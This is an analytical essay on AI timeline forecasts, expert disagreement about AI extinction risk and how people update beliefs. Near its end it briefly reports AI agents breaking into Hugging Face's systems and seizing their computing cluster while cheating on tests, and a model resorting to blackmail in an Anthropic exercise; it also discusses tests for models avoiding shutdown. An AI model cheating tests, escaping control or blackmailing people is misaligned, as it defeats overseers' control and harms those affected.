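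Some data from the same month suggested slower progress. Naam shows that the length of the real research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* predicted. Both findings can be true, because an AI can make researchers much faster even if they still have to supervise it. But a Superhuman AI Researcher would have to work without supervision, so OpenAI's data are a good reason to doubt the earliest dates.

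### Objections to the models

In June 2025, the pseudonymous blogger titotal published a detailed critique of the model behind *AI 2027*. In one version of the model, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before, so an endless series of doublings takes only ten times as long as the first. If the first takes 4.5 months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whether it starts at one minute or one hour. The date therefore depends almost entirely on the assumed acceleration and hardly at all on current AI abilities. The infinite horizon itself could make sense, since an AI might be able to handle tasks of any length.

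The critique also showed that a graph the authors had circulated did not match their model's typical results. The authors apologized for the graph and dropped one of their arguments for acceleration, but still thought acceleration likely. The mistake also affected the grading, because by early 2026 time horizons had grown at 66% of the pace predicted by the faulty curve but 104% of the pace in a central run of the actual model. The disagreement about acceleration persisted and was one of the group's reasons for adding the uplift method in August.

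A broader objection is that nobody can attach meaningful dates to something that has never happened. One reader compared the small changes in Kokotajlo's probabilities to arguing over coin tosses, and small differences between his dates do mean little. Another reader noticed that his August median for AGI, November 2028, came a month before his median for a Superhuman AI Researcher, even though an AI that beats top experts at virtually everything should also be able to replace researchers.

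The group is open about how wide its ranges are. According to the same reader, the uplift method gave Kokotajlo a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by November 2026 and a 90% chance by May 2031. The forecasters also adjust for what their model might be missing. Brendan Halstead, who published his first forecasts in August, thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was overconfident and lowered it to 60%.

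Lifland has long moved his dates later than the model's to allow for unknown errors. In 2025 the model's median for a superhuman coder was December 2028, but he chose 2030, and in August 2026 he was glad he had. By November, with AI researchers expected in 2027, both dates looked too late. Unknown errors can make a forecast too late or too early, so it is safer to widen the range in both directions. Halstead widened the later end.

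More data won't necessarily narrow the range. One author, answering a question on the AI Futures Project's blog, expected a year of data to reduce uncertainty on average. But uncertainty could grow if progress was disappointing, because the remaining possible dates would spread over more years.

These forecasts leave deep uncertainty, since people can still dispute the model itself. But critics can check the steps and find the one they disagree with, which they can't do when a commentator says only that AGI is "close". For example, titotal could identify the acceleration assumption because it was published.

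### How newspapers reported the revisions

When the group published its new model at the end of December 2025, several newspapers treated the longer timelines as a retreat. The Guardian's headline said a leading expert had delayed the timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* described a delayed "doom timeline", with superintelligence now forecast for 2034. In Croatia, tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?* reported that Kokotajlo had changed his mind about the end of the world and moved the year, though the article also mentioned that 2027 had only been the most likely date.

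The AI Futures Project objected that such reports compared different things. The 2027 date was a modal year, while the new dates came from running the model with median parameters. Those parameters were also Lifland's, which the group's website showed by default, and Lifland had always expected AGI later than Kokotajlo. In a like-for-like comparison, Kokotajlo's forecast moved from 2028 to December 2030, which is still a large revision in nine months. The newspapers correctly reported that he now expected AGI later, but they wrongly implied that he had once been confident about 2027.

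The group accepts some of the blame because it had not reported its original medians prominently. It made a similar mistake in November, when the full title of its update said that the intelligence explosion would probably happen in 2027 "after all". That wording suggests a return to an earlier prediction, but Lifland had never predicted a date that early. Readers can tell whether a forecaster has changed her mind by comparing the probabilities she gave to the same event by the same date. In early 2025, Kokotajlo put the probability of AGI by the end of 2027 at about 50%. His estimate fell to 23% in August 2026 and then rose to somewhere between 35% and 65%.

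Even that comparison needs care, because the question changed slightly. Since August 2026, the group has forecast what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Its earlier forecasts were unclear about whether they allowed for governments slowing AI development. If governments do intervene and AGI arrives in 2032, the delay they caused will not make the later forecasts wrong.

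### Planning with signposts

Organizations can also prepare for AGI without settling on a date. They can choose signposts, which are observable developments that trigger a specific action whenever they occur. This fits the approach Lempert and colleagues recommend under deep uncertainty, since people who disagree about when AGI will arrive can still agree on what to do if a signpost appears.

Anthropic has adopted a signpost of this kind. According to Rodriguez, the company plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring all its AI development by the time AI doubles the pace of its research progress. In August 2026, Anthropic said it did not believe it had reached that point. METR's report in November estimated a pace close to it, and Zvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought the company had already reached it. The plan did not require anyone to predict a date, but Anthropic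 and Cotra still disagreed about whether the point had been reached.

Readers can also use signposts to test someone else's forecast before its deadline. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expects that events will have clearly disproved Anthropic's prediction by mid-2027. Its author instead expects that by early 2027 AI will speed up research engineering at leading companies by perhaps 2x and will succeed more often than not at tasks that take a skilled engineer a full working day. The choice of measure matters here too, because by autumn 2026 models had passed the working-day mark on METR's tasks but not on OpenAI's internal ones.

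A signpost is useful only if it appears early enough to act on. If a company needs 18 months to secure its models, it can't wait for a sign that comes 6 months before the danger. It needs at least a rough forecast to decide when to start, and it can choose an earlier signpost if the first would come too late. Zvi thinks a plan is bad if it fails when superintelligence arrives in 2027, and equally bad if it depends on that happening. For this company, a 20% chance of needing the security in 2027 may be reason enough to start now, whether the median forecast is 2028 or 2031.

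## Eight weeks of argument between skeptics and worried experts

People who expect AGI at different times can sometimes agree on a signpost. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute looked for signposts on a harder question, whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Eleven skeptics and eleven worried experts argued for eight weeks about the risk and what evidence would change their minds. By the end, each group could explain the other's views well, but their typical estimates of the risk still differed by more than a factor of 100.

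### The participants and their estimates

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, call the method an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together, with moderators, to describe each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence should change their minds. A version appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025).

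The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had given AI extinction by 2100 less than a 1% chance in the institute's 2022 tournament. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Recruitment for this group began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

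Participants read background material, made forecasts and argued in an online forum. Every two weeks, each had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarized each other's views. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Their estimates changed little:

| Estimate of the risk by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
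| Skeptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The skeptics' median rose while their mean fell, so they did not move in any clear direction. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. But three of the six, including one who went from 60% to 30%, cited policy responses to AI, which had begun to attract much more attention after GPT-4's release that March. The fall in the concerned group's median therefore overstates the effect of the skeptics' arguments.

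### Four explanations for the disagreement

The collaboration is evidence that the superforecasters understood the case for AI risk, which some readers of the 2022 tournament had doubted. In a final survey, each group listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched the ones each group gave for its own side. Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence in their summary and strong evidence in their conclusion. Moderate seems right, because someone can repeat an argument without seeing its force, and some participants complained that the other side misunderstood them.

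The groups expected different things to happen by 2030, but learning what happens would remove little of their disagreement about the risk.

Expectations about the more distant future explained more of the disagreement. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work by 2100 (the median skeptic put the chance at 90% and the median concerned participant at 88%). But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median skeptic expected this in 2450. Skeptics expected robots to improve slowly and many important tasks to still require people.

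The groups nearly agreed about the risk over the next thousand years. The median skeptic gave a 30% chance, and the median concerned participant 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a halving of the population or very low human well-being. The concerned group put most of that probability before 2100, while the skeptics spread it over the centuries. This agreement depends on combining extinction with lesser disasters. The median probability that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100 was 12% in the concerned group and 0.02% among the skeptics. But asking only about extinction can understate how worried someone is. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary broadly shared the concerned group's views but thought extinction perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes overall.

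The groups also differed in ways that had little to do with AI. Skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that many things would have to go wrong in sequence before humanity died out. Many in the concerned group thought a long chain of things would have to go right for humanity to survive, since other large animals often died out after humans arrived. Suppose the chain has five independent steps, each with a 50% chance. The probability of catastrophe is about 3% if catastrophe requires all five steps, and about 97% if survival requires all five.

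*Why They Disagree*, a study of AI-risk debates on Lex Fridman's podcast, sorts the disputed premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. In those terms, the institute's participants disagreed mainly about causal premises. Both groups expected similarly powerful AI this century but disagreed about its consequences. The concerned group was willing to rely on multi-step theoretical arguments about those consequences, while the skeptics wanted real demonstrations.

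### What a crux is worth

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, most of them events that could happen by 2030. For the most promising ones, each participant estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated what the participant's estimate of catastrophe should be if the event did not happen.

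In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, a concerned participant puts the risk at 25%. She sees a 20% chance of an event that would lower her estimate to 6.2%. If it doesn't happen, she will move to 29.7%. Her average future estimate is

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 1.24% + 23.76% = 25%

This matches her present estimate, as it must.

A valuable crux combines a reasonable chance of happening with a large effect on belief. Rosenberg and colleagues measure the effect with logarithms, because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. If p is the old estimate and q the new one, the information gained is

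q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

In the example, this is 0.123 if the event happens and 0.006 if it doesn't. The average, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is about 0.029. An oracle that revealed whether AI would cause a catastrophe would be worth 0.562, so the crux is worth about 5% as much as the oracle. The best question was also worth about 5% as much as the oracle to the median concerned participant. For the median skeptic it was worth about 10% as much, but the oracle itself was worth far less, since someone who puts the risk at 0.1% has little uncertainty to remove.

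An event that would greatly change people's estimates can still be a poor crux if it is unlikely to happen. The median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 2% if researchers found a convincing theoretical way to make AI reliably pursue the goals people intend, but the group gave this only a 5% chance of happening by 2030. In both groups, the answers to some popular questions would not change the median person's estimate, including whether the US economy would grow by 4% a year and whether the government would require testing of AI systems.

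### Why the best crux would close so little of the gap

The crux expected to bring the groups closest together was about dangerous abilities. It asked whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar organization would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its value with a typical pair, whom they call Yael and Blake:

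| | Yael (concerned) | Blake (skeptic) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a yes | 31.5% | 15% | |
| Risk estimate now | 22.9% | 0.20% | 22.7 |
| Risk estimate after a yes | 30.5% | 0.22% | 30.3 |
| Risk estimate after a no | 19.4% | 0.20% | 19.2 |

A no would narrow the gap between them, but a yes would widen it, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. Rosenberg and colleagues combine the two estimates of the chance of a yes into one of about 22%, which makes the expected gap about 21.7 points, one point less than now. On their logarithmic measure, the reduction is about 5%.

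The expected gap in points shrinks only because Yael thinks a yes is more likely than the combined figure implies. If Yael and Blake had agreed on the chance of a yes, the expected gap would have stayed the same, because each person's average future estimate equals their present one.

A crux can therefore settle a large disagreement only if people disagree about whether an event will happen but agree about what it would mean. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine Alice, who puts the risk at 1%, and Bob, who puts it at 40%. Alice sees a 1% chance that AI will cause explosive economic growth by 2030, and Bob sees a 44% chance. Both would raise their risk estimates to 90% if it happened and lower them to below 1% if it didn't, so by 2030 they would agree almost completely.

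The participants often disagreed about what an event would mean. Ten of the 22 thought explosive growth by 2070 would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four saw no effect. The skeptics also could not expect their estimates to change much. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can consistently give at most a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%, since a higher chance would put the average of their possible future estimates above 0.1%. And in 2030 the groups could still disagree about the following 70 years.

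### What has happened to the capability questions

Several of the capabilities that participants named have since arrived or come close:

| Question for 2030 | Concerned | Skeptics | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI supplies key parts of the solution to a famous open mathematics problem | 10% | 20% | Almost certainly yes |
| AI reliably writes over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 65% | 70% | Unclear, because "reliably" is a strict test |
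| AI forecasts better than a team of ten superforecasters | 33% | 19% | Close to the best human forecasters |
| METR or a similar group finds the three dangerous abilities | 25% | 1% | Open until the end of 2030 |

The mathematics question covered the Collatz conjecture, the unsolved problems on Hilbert's list and the Millennium Prize Problems. The Riemann hypothesis is on both lists, so the proof by Alpöge and Claude should count once the panel of judges rules. Both groups had thought this unlikely, and the worried experts had given it half the probability that the skeptics did.

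Yet almost nobody expected such a result to change their view of the risk. The median estimate among concerned participants was 20% if AI solved one of the problems and about 24% if it didn't. Among skeptics, the medians were 0.12% and 0.10%. A worried expert who now treats the Riemann proof as strong evidence of danger is giving it more weight than her group did in advance. She may have good reasons, since participants spent only about ten minutes on that question, but she should be able to explain them.

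The crux about dangerous abilities would matter more, but METR's time horizons do not resolve it. A model could complete software work that would take a person a week and still be unable to acquire resources or avoid being shut down.

In August 2025, METR and the institute published a pilot survey of 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters that used more specific questions. The median expert gave a 20% chance that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. If AI could outdo human researchers on month-long open-ended projects, the medians would be 20.5% and 18%, which would remove most of the two groups' disagreement about acceleration.

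The experts and superforecasters would still disagree about what acceleration would do to society. The experts' medians were above 18% for each of four extreme events, such as world energy use halving or doubling within a year, while the superforecasters' medians were below 0.5%. Assuming a tenfold acceleration did not close the gap. The sample was tiny, but the pattern resembles the 2023 result. Tests of what AI can do are more likely to settle arguments about capabilities than about consequences.

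### Motivated reasoning and honest disagreement

The institute lists motivated reasoning as one possible reason so much argument changed so little. The psychologist Ziva Kunda gave the standard account in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). People who want to reach a conclusion can't just decide to believe it, because they also want a justification that would persuade a neutral observer. Their wish affects how they search for that justification, including which facts they remember and which standards of proof they apply. So they can feel objective throughout. People who mainly want to be accurate tend to think longer and more carefully.

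In one of Kunda's experiments, people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who drank a lot of coffee found it less convincing than women who drank little. Among men, whom the claim didn't threaten, heavy and light coffee drinkers found it about equally convincing.

Honest disagreement over priors can look similar from outside. Evidence that both sides read the same way can even widen the gap between them in percentage points. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 would move a skeptic from 0.1% to 0.3% and a worried expert from 25% to 50%. The skeptic would need a ratio of 333 to reach 25%.

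The continued disagreement between the institute's participants is weak evidence of bias in either group. A theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann says that rational people with the same priors cannot disagree if their current probabilities and their rationality are common knowledge. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* discusses this theorem but calls the assumption of identical priors problematic. The participants clearly had different priors, and they did not fully trust each other's reasoning, so the theorem does not rule out their disagreement.

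### Signs that separate the two

One sign of motivated reasoning is scrutinizing unwelcome evidence more closely than welcome evidence. A person can check for this by imagining the same study with the opposite result. A critic who cites METR's first trial, which had 16 developers, should ask whether she would have believed a trial that small if it had found a speedup. An AI company employee who dismisses the trial as too small should ask why he trusts an informal poll of his colleagues.

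Another sign is shifting standards, where someone asks for a particular result, gets it and then asks for a harder one. A critic may be doing this if they once said AI could never prove an important theorem and now say that only proofs that explain something count. Litt is in a stronger position because he said in advance that his bet was an imperfect measure of research ability.

Company staff can also shift their standards. Anthropic's promise of extra precautions gives it a reason to conclude that AI has not yet doubled the pace of its research, though METR's range is also wide enough that people could honestly disagree.

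Safety advocates face a similar test over dangerous abilities. Some concerned participants thought that if METR found such abilities, it would raise their estimate of the risk, and others thought it would lower their estimate by showing that the tests worked. Either view is reasonable. But someone who would become more worried whether or not METR found them is making a mistake, because her average future estimate would be higher than her present one.

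Conclusions that match a person's income or group membership are the easiest sign to notice, but also the hardest to interpret. Company employees may own shares that rise with expectations of AI. Critics may have an audience that wants to hear that AI is overrated, and safety advocates may depend on donors who think the risk is high. But people also choose jobs, audiences and donors that suit what they already believe, and they can profit from a belief that is correct. Todd found that company leaders, who had much to gain from high expectations, forecast recent AI progress better than superforecasters did.

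Critics have used this kind of argument against people who warn about AI. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a *Nature* editorial which argued that talk of all-powerful machines helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. The paper replies that some of the field's leading scientists, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley, have raised these concerns, and that *Nature* had no comparable expertise behind its dismissal. Even if fear of AI helps the companies, that is little evidence about whether the fear is justified.

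Group membership could also have shaped the case for worry. According to *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority after informal discussions with researchers and investors who had already raised the alarm. Its cofounder Holden Karnofsky concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise, and he knew of nobody who had clearly thought more about the subject than Nick Bostrom and the staff of MIRI, a research institute focused on AI risk. He may have been right, but a funder that finds its experts mainly among worried people needs to correct for selection bias. Open Philanthropy later helped choose the concerned group for this study.

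In the study, each group's most informative question for 2030 was whether experts of its own kind would change their minds. The median skeptic's estimate would rise to 1% if the typical superforecaster's reached 5%. The median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6% if at least three of five named safety researchers halved theirs, which would not change the median skeptic's estimate. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely explanation is that participants expected people they trust to change their minds only for good reasons, though it could also be group loyalty.

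### The charge against Bio Anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", written at Open Philanthropy, is a test case for these signs. Cotra used the human brain to estimate how much computing power it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy, and then asked when someone could afford it. Her median estimate was around 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, and many forecasters now think even that is too late. One large error was assuming that algorithms would improve more slowly than they did.

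One critic has suggested that social pressure largely fixed Cotra's date in advance, since a much earlier one would have sounded absurd in 2020. The critic suspects the same of a risk estimate by Joe Carlsmith, then her colleague, but does not accuse either of deceit. Cotra later moved her date earlier, as opinion around her moved the same way, and she attributed the change more to further thought and conversation than to events. She reached the new date by changing about five parts of the argument, so the original method could have produced an earlier date.

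A defender replies that only one study of algorithmic progress existed when Cotra wrote, so she had little freedom in choosing the number that mattered most. Her revision also came before ChatGPT changed public opinion. People correct honest mistakes, too, by thinking further and talking to others.

The evidence that social pressure shaped Cotra's forecast is weak. Suppose she had a 90% chance of later moving in the same direction as her peers if it did, and a 70% chance if it did not, since the same arguments were reaching everyone. The likelihood ratio is then only about 1.3. Drafts showing that she changed a parameter after seeing an unwelcome date would be much stronger evidence, while drafts showing that she set the parameters before she saw the date would count against the charge.

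### When polarization can be rational

The philosopher Kevin Dorst, who commented on the institute's study, argues in *Rational Polarization* (2023) that sensible people's views can predictably move further apart when evidence is ambiguous, meaning that they can't be sure how they should respond to it.

Dorst's main example is a word puzzle. A coin toss decides whether a string of letters with gaps can be completed to make a word, with heads meaning it can. Someone who finds the word knows the coin landed heads. Someone who doesn't find it can't tell whether there was no word or she missed an obvious one, so she should lower her confidence in heads only moderately.

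Suppose she finds half of the words that exist. She will then be certain of heads a quarter of the time. If her confidence in heads falls to 40% the rest of the time, it will average 55%. A second group, for whom tails means there is a word, would average 45%. The groups now disagree on average about a fair coin, although each person answered more accurately than by guessing. If she knew her success rate and had perfect confidence in her own reasoning, her confidence in heads would fall to 33% instead of 40%, and the average would stay at 50%. Dorst argues that people judging real arguments rarely know their success rate or have perfect confidence in their reasoning.

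Scrutinizing the other side's arguments more closely than one's own is weaker evidence of bias than it seems. Finding a flaw is clear evidence against an argument, but failing to find one is ambiguous, because the flaw may have been missed. People may therefore reasonably spend their time on arguments where they expect to find flaws, which are usually the other side's. A skeptic who examines every step of a theory of AI takeover and a worried expert who examines every claim that progress will stall could both be reasoning well and still end up further apart in their views.

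But Dorst's argument shows only that polarization can be rational, not that any particular case is. Someone who knows that she mainly searches for her opponents' mistakes can also predict which way her beliefs will drift and correct for some of it. The argument also doesn't justify shifting standards or ignoring a result that a person had agreed would be clear.

### Remedies

Understanding the other side better did little to resolve this disagreement. The institute's participants learned to summarize each other's arguments but hardly changed their views. Saying in advance what would change one's mind is more promising, because people can then see later whether their standards have shifted. They can also check that their possible future estimates average out to their present one.

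People are not very good at predicting their own reactions, though. Participants estimated twice how the risk would change if AI caused two disasters by 2030, the second much larger than the first. When they spent ten minutes on the question, the median concerned participant said the risk would rise to 37%. When they spent an hour, the median was 17%, lower than the group's starting estimate. Concerned participants also often said that particular AI policies would barely affect their estimates, but some lowered them substantially when governments began to take AI risk seriously. It is best to treat a list of cruxes as a draft and to record the date and reason for each change.

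Opponents can also agree on a test of whether people are updating properly. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (Bowes, 2025) describes two preregistered studies of 6,181 people in the United States that tested rival hypotheses about whether political ideology is associated with less evidence-based updating. A similar study could give AI company staff, critics and safety advocates the same evidence, some welcome and some unwelcome to each group, and compare how much each group changes its views.

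One skeptic in the institute's project noticed a mistake in their own forecast without any new evidence. This participant had put the risk at 0.000001%, but also thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change that number, almost certainly upward. The skeptic realized that the number must therefore be too low and multiplied it by ten. They later multiplied it by ten again, this time "with frankly very little in the way of logic".

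## Expecting to be more worried later

One skeptic in the institute's project realized that a risk estimate would probably rise later. At about the same time, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith noticed a similar problem in his own beliefs. His *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), written soon after GPT-4's release, describes a common pattern. A company releases a better model, people try it, and many of them become more worried that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. This makes sense if the model surprised them, but if they had expected models to get this good, their earlier estimate of the risk was probably too low.

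### What he believed and what felt real

When Carlsmith first heard about AI risk, in 2013, he laughed and asked whether it was like the film *I, Robot*. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* persuaded him to take the argument seriously, but he still couldn't picture the danger. Someone at the institute where he worked answered "whirling knives" when he asked how to imagine AI killing everyone.

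He distinguishes his explicit model (the beliefs he would state and defend) from his gut, which kept expecting normal life. At first he thought his gut's calm was a reason to doubt the argument. He now gives that calm less weight, partly because people are also slow to accept, at a gut level, things they know for certain, such as their own death.

Carlsmith also noticed gut reactions to things he had already predicted. He had expected language models to improve quickly, yet part of him was surprised when he tried the latest ones. In April 2023 he read a paper about 25 AI characters in a simulated town who organized a Valentine's Day party, and he felt more inclined to believe that humans live in a simulation. But a friend had told him months earlier that such simulations were coming, and he hadn't doubted it, so the paper added almost nothing to his explicit model.

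One reader had a similar experience with ChatGPT and GPT-4 but could not find a clear thesis in the essay. The essay's clearest claim is that there is a mathematical limit on how much more worried a consistent person can expect to become.

### The limit on expected worry

The limit follows from the rule that a person's average future belief must equal her present one, which Yudkowsky calls *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. Suppose she now gives a claim probability p, and r is the chance that her belief will ever reach some higher level q. Imagine that she follows the news only until her belief first reaches q, or to the end if it never does. Her belief when she stops must still average p. With probability r it is at least q, and otherwise it is at least zero. So p is at least r × q, which means that

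chance of ever reaching q ≤ p ÷ q

This gives the following upper limits:

| Estimate now | Ever reaching 2% | Ever reaching 10% | Ever reaching 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 50% | 10% | 2% |
| 5% | Already above | 50% | 10% |

A bet shows why breaking the limit is a mistake. If a ticket were certain to pay $100 in the event of an AI catastrophe, someone who puts the risk at 1% should value the ticket at $1. If she also sees a 10% chance that she will one day put the risk at 50%, she could keep the ticket and sell it for $50 then. That 10% chance of $50 is worth $5 to her today, so she can't also think the ticket is worth only $1. *The diachronic Bayesian* (2025) uses betting in a similar way to test whether a person's beliefs stay coherent as they change over time.

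The limit is very strict for people who are almost certain there is no danger. Carlsmith's example is the philosopher David Thorstad, who once put the risk at 0.00002%, or one in five million. Someone with that estimate can expect at most a 1 in 50,000 chance of ever raising it to 1%. If a new model then leads her to raise it that far, either she has seen something she thought extraordinarily unlikely, or her old estimate was wrong. She can't attribute the change to the model's abilities if she had expected them.

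### Likely small rises and unlikely large falls

Carlsmith points out that someone can follow the same rule and still predict which way her beliefs will probably move, though some people think the rule forbids this. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election can be 99% sure that tomorrow's newspaper will make her more confident. The likely small rise to 100% is balanced by a 1% chance of a fall to zero.

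A person who puts the risk from AI at 20% can be in a similar position. Suppose she gives an 80% chance to AGI arriving by 2040, and thinks the risk is 25% if it does and zero if it doesn't. Her overall estimate is 0.8 × 25%, or 20%. She should expect to become more worried as AGI approaches, because there is an 80% chance that her estimate will rise to 25%. She shouldn't move to 25% now, though, because that would ignore the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive and her estimate falls to zero.

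Carlsmith borrows a similar example from the researcher Katja Grace. People in a boat think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead and a 10% chance that such a waterfall would be deadly, so they put their risk of dying at 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign a mile downstream will say so. They will probably pass that point without seeing a sign, and their estimate of the risk will rise to 10%.

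The more certain a person is that her worry will grow, the less it can grow. For someone now at 20%, the limits are:

| Chance of becoming more worried | Highest average estimate after a rise |
|---|---|
| 50% | 40% |
| 80% | 25% |
| 90% | 22.2% |
| 95% | 21.1% |

These figures assume that her estimate falls to zero whenever it doesn't rise. If it had an 80% chance of rising and otherwise fell only to 10%, it could rise to just 22.5% on average.

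Carlsmith found that his own estimate failed this kind of check. In a 2021 report, he had put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that people would build AI advanced enough to cause it at 65%. So once such AI existed, he should have expected to put the risk at about 8% (5% ÷ 0.65). But when he imagined facing machines that outdid people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than that. He soon more than doubled his overall estimate.

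The doubling alone is weak evidence of a mistake, since someone with consistent beliefs can have up to a 50% chance of it. The comparison with 8% is more informative, and he could have made it in 2021 without any new evidence.

In December 2025, Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* called the 5% estimate a blatant "Multiple Stage Fallacy", the mistake of splitting an event into many steps, giving each a modest probability, and multiplying them into a number that is far too small. If the 65% step were followed by five more with a 60% chance each, the result would be 5%, but at 75% each it would be 15%. People may not notice much difference between 60% and 75%, but they can often tell whether they would put the risk at only 8% once the first step had happened.

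### What the argument does not require

The argument implies that a person's current estimate should be the average of the estimates she might later hold, weighted by their probability, rather than the most alarmed of them. If she sees a 25% chance of ending up at 60% and a 75% chance of ending up at 4%, she should be at 18% now. Carlsmith warns against advice to "just update all the way" when one's beliefs have been moving in one direction. A voter whose confidence that a candidate will win has risen to 95% because of good polls should not jump to 100% just to avoid another rise.

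The limit on predictable changes in belief applies only to future beliefs that a person expects to have good grounds for, not to every feeling she can predict. Someone who is afraid of flying may know that a crash will seem quite likely to her on the plane, but that gives her no reason to think a crash is likely now.

Carlsmith calls this a matter of judgment. On AI, he tends to trust his future self, who will have seen more. He also thinks that being close to something can teach a person what it means. He writes that a journalist may have the right casualty count, but he trusts the soldier to know what a casualty is. That comparison supports a narrower point than he needs, because the soldier knows better how terrible a death is but not necessarily how likely the next one is. Seeing a powerful AI up close could convince someone that a catastrophe would be worse than she had imagined. That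 would be a good reason to do more to prevent one, but not to think one more likely.

Another of his examples has the same gap. Someone thinks the risk will be 20% if GPT-6 turns out to be "scary smart", so she agrees to sell the $100 ticket for $30 in that case. The model arrives, she is frightened, and her estimate rises to 50%. She now has to sell a ticket she values at $50 for $30. At least one of her two estimates was wrong, but the arithmetic doesn't show whether she was too calm before or is too frightened now.

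### Vividness and evidence in 2026

Several people described changes of this kind in 2026. Some of these changes came after the news that OpenAI agents in training had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on their tests.

*The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* was written by someone at an AI safety organization who had found the case for worry intellectually convincing since 2022 but felt skeptical deep down. The writer had put the risk at 5–15%, and admits basing that number on "vibes". After the incident, the writer came to see a serious loss of control as the default outcome unless society responds, and says the vividness of the incident removed a "protective emotional buffer".

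But the incident was also evidence. The writer had earlier scoffed at the idea that an AI being evaluated in a lab would decide to escape. Someone who thinks an event is ridiculous and then learns that something close to it has happened should change their mind, whether or not the news is vivid. Vividness is needed only to explain any change beyond what the evidence justifies, and we can't judge the size of that excess because the writer gives no new number. A reader who replied had felt the same shift after METR's report on Anthropic, which is much less dramatic than a break-in.

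In another account, *Why I've changed my view on AI in the last 3 months* (2026), the writer recalls being visibly shaken by the news in late July and spending that evening curled up. It later emerged that OpenAI had made basic security errors and that one group of agents had taken control of the computing cluster it ran on. Those details justify more concern, but the writer didn't know them in July, so this one case is weak evidence that such strong feelings are reliable.

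Some people become more worried gradually. Borretti (2026), in *The Education of a Doomer*, describes going from optimism to extreme concern, partly through many small observations. Borretti saw, for example, a paper against using language models in mathematics that a model appeared to have written, and people settling arguments with screenshots of ChatGPT, and came to expect that people would willingly hand control to AI. Vividness doesn't explain this change well. But once Borretti knew that people were handing their writing to AI, more examples were to be expected and should have had little further effect. Anyone whose beliefs have moved the same way many times should ask whether they can already predict the next ten examples.

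Some researchers make their results vivid on purpose. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team on an exercise in which an AI model resorted to blackmail. The aim was to have results "visceral enough to land with people", especially policymakers who had never thought about the risk. Such a demonstration proves that the behavior is possible, but it is much weaker evidence about how common the behavior is, because researchers looking for a striking case might find one even if the behavior is rare.

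Familiarity can also make people too calm. Carlsmith notes that when AI reaches a milestone he once feared, he is still sitting in the same apartment with the same back pain, and he finds it hard to believe that this is what he was afraid of.

### What contact adds when the ability was expected

The same arithmetic limits how much someone can learn from trying a model that does what she expected. If she thought there was a 90% chance that the model had some ability, seeing that ability can multiply her estimate of the risk by at most 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.11. An estimate of 20% can rise to at most 22.2%, and only if she thought there was no risk without the ability.

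If she still comes away at 40%, there are three likely explanations. She may have noticed something she had not predicted, such as the model ignoring an instruction or hiding a mistake. Her old estimate may have left out things she already knew, in which case the new one may be better. Or she may be reacting to how real it felt. To start telling these apart, she can list what she saw and how likely she would have thought each item the day before. If nothing on the list would have surprised her, she got little new evidence from the model, and she should recheck the reasoning behind both numbers.

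Firsthand use is therefore most informative where a person had no firm expectations. She can learn from a published score that a model completes week-long tasks, but perhaps not how it behaves when it gets stuck. Carlsmith gave a similar reason for leaving Open Philanthropy in November 2025 to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. He wrote that he wanted more direct contact with the development of advanced AI, which he had been writing about from a distance.

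### Changing one's mind without new evidence

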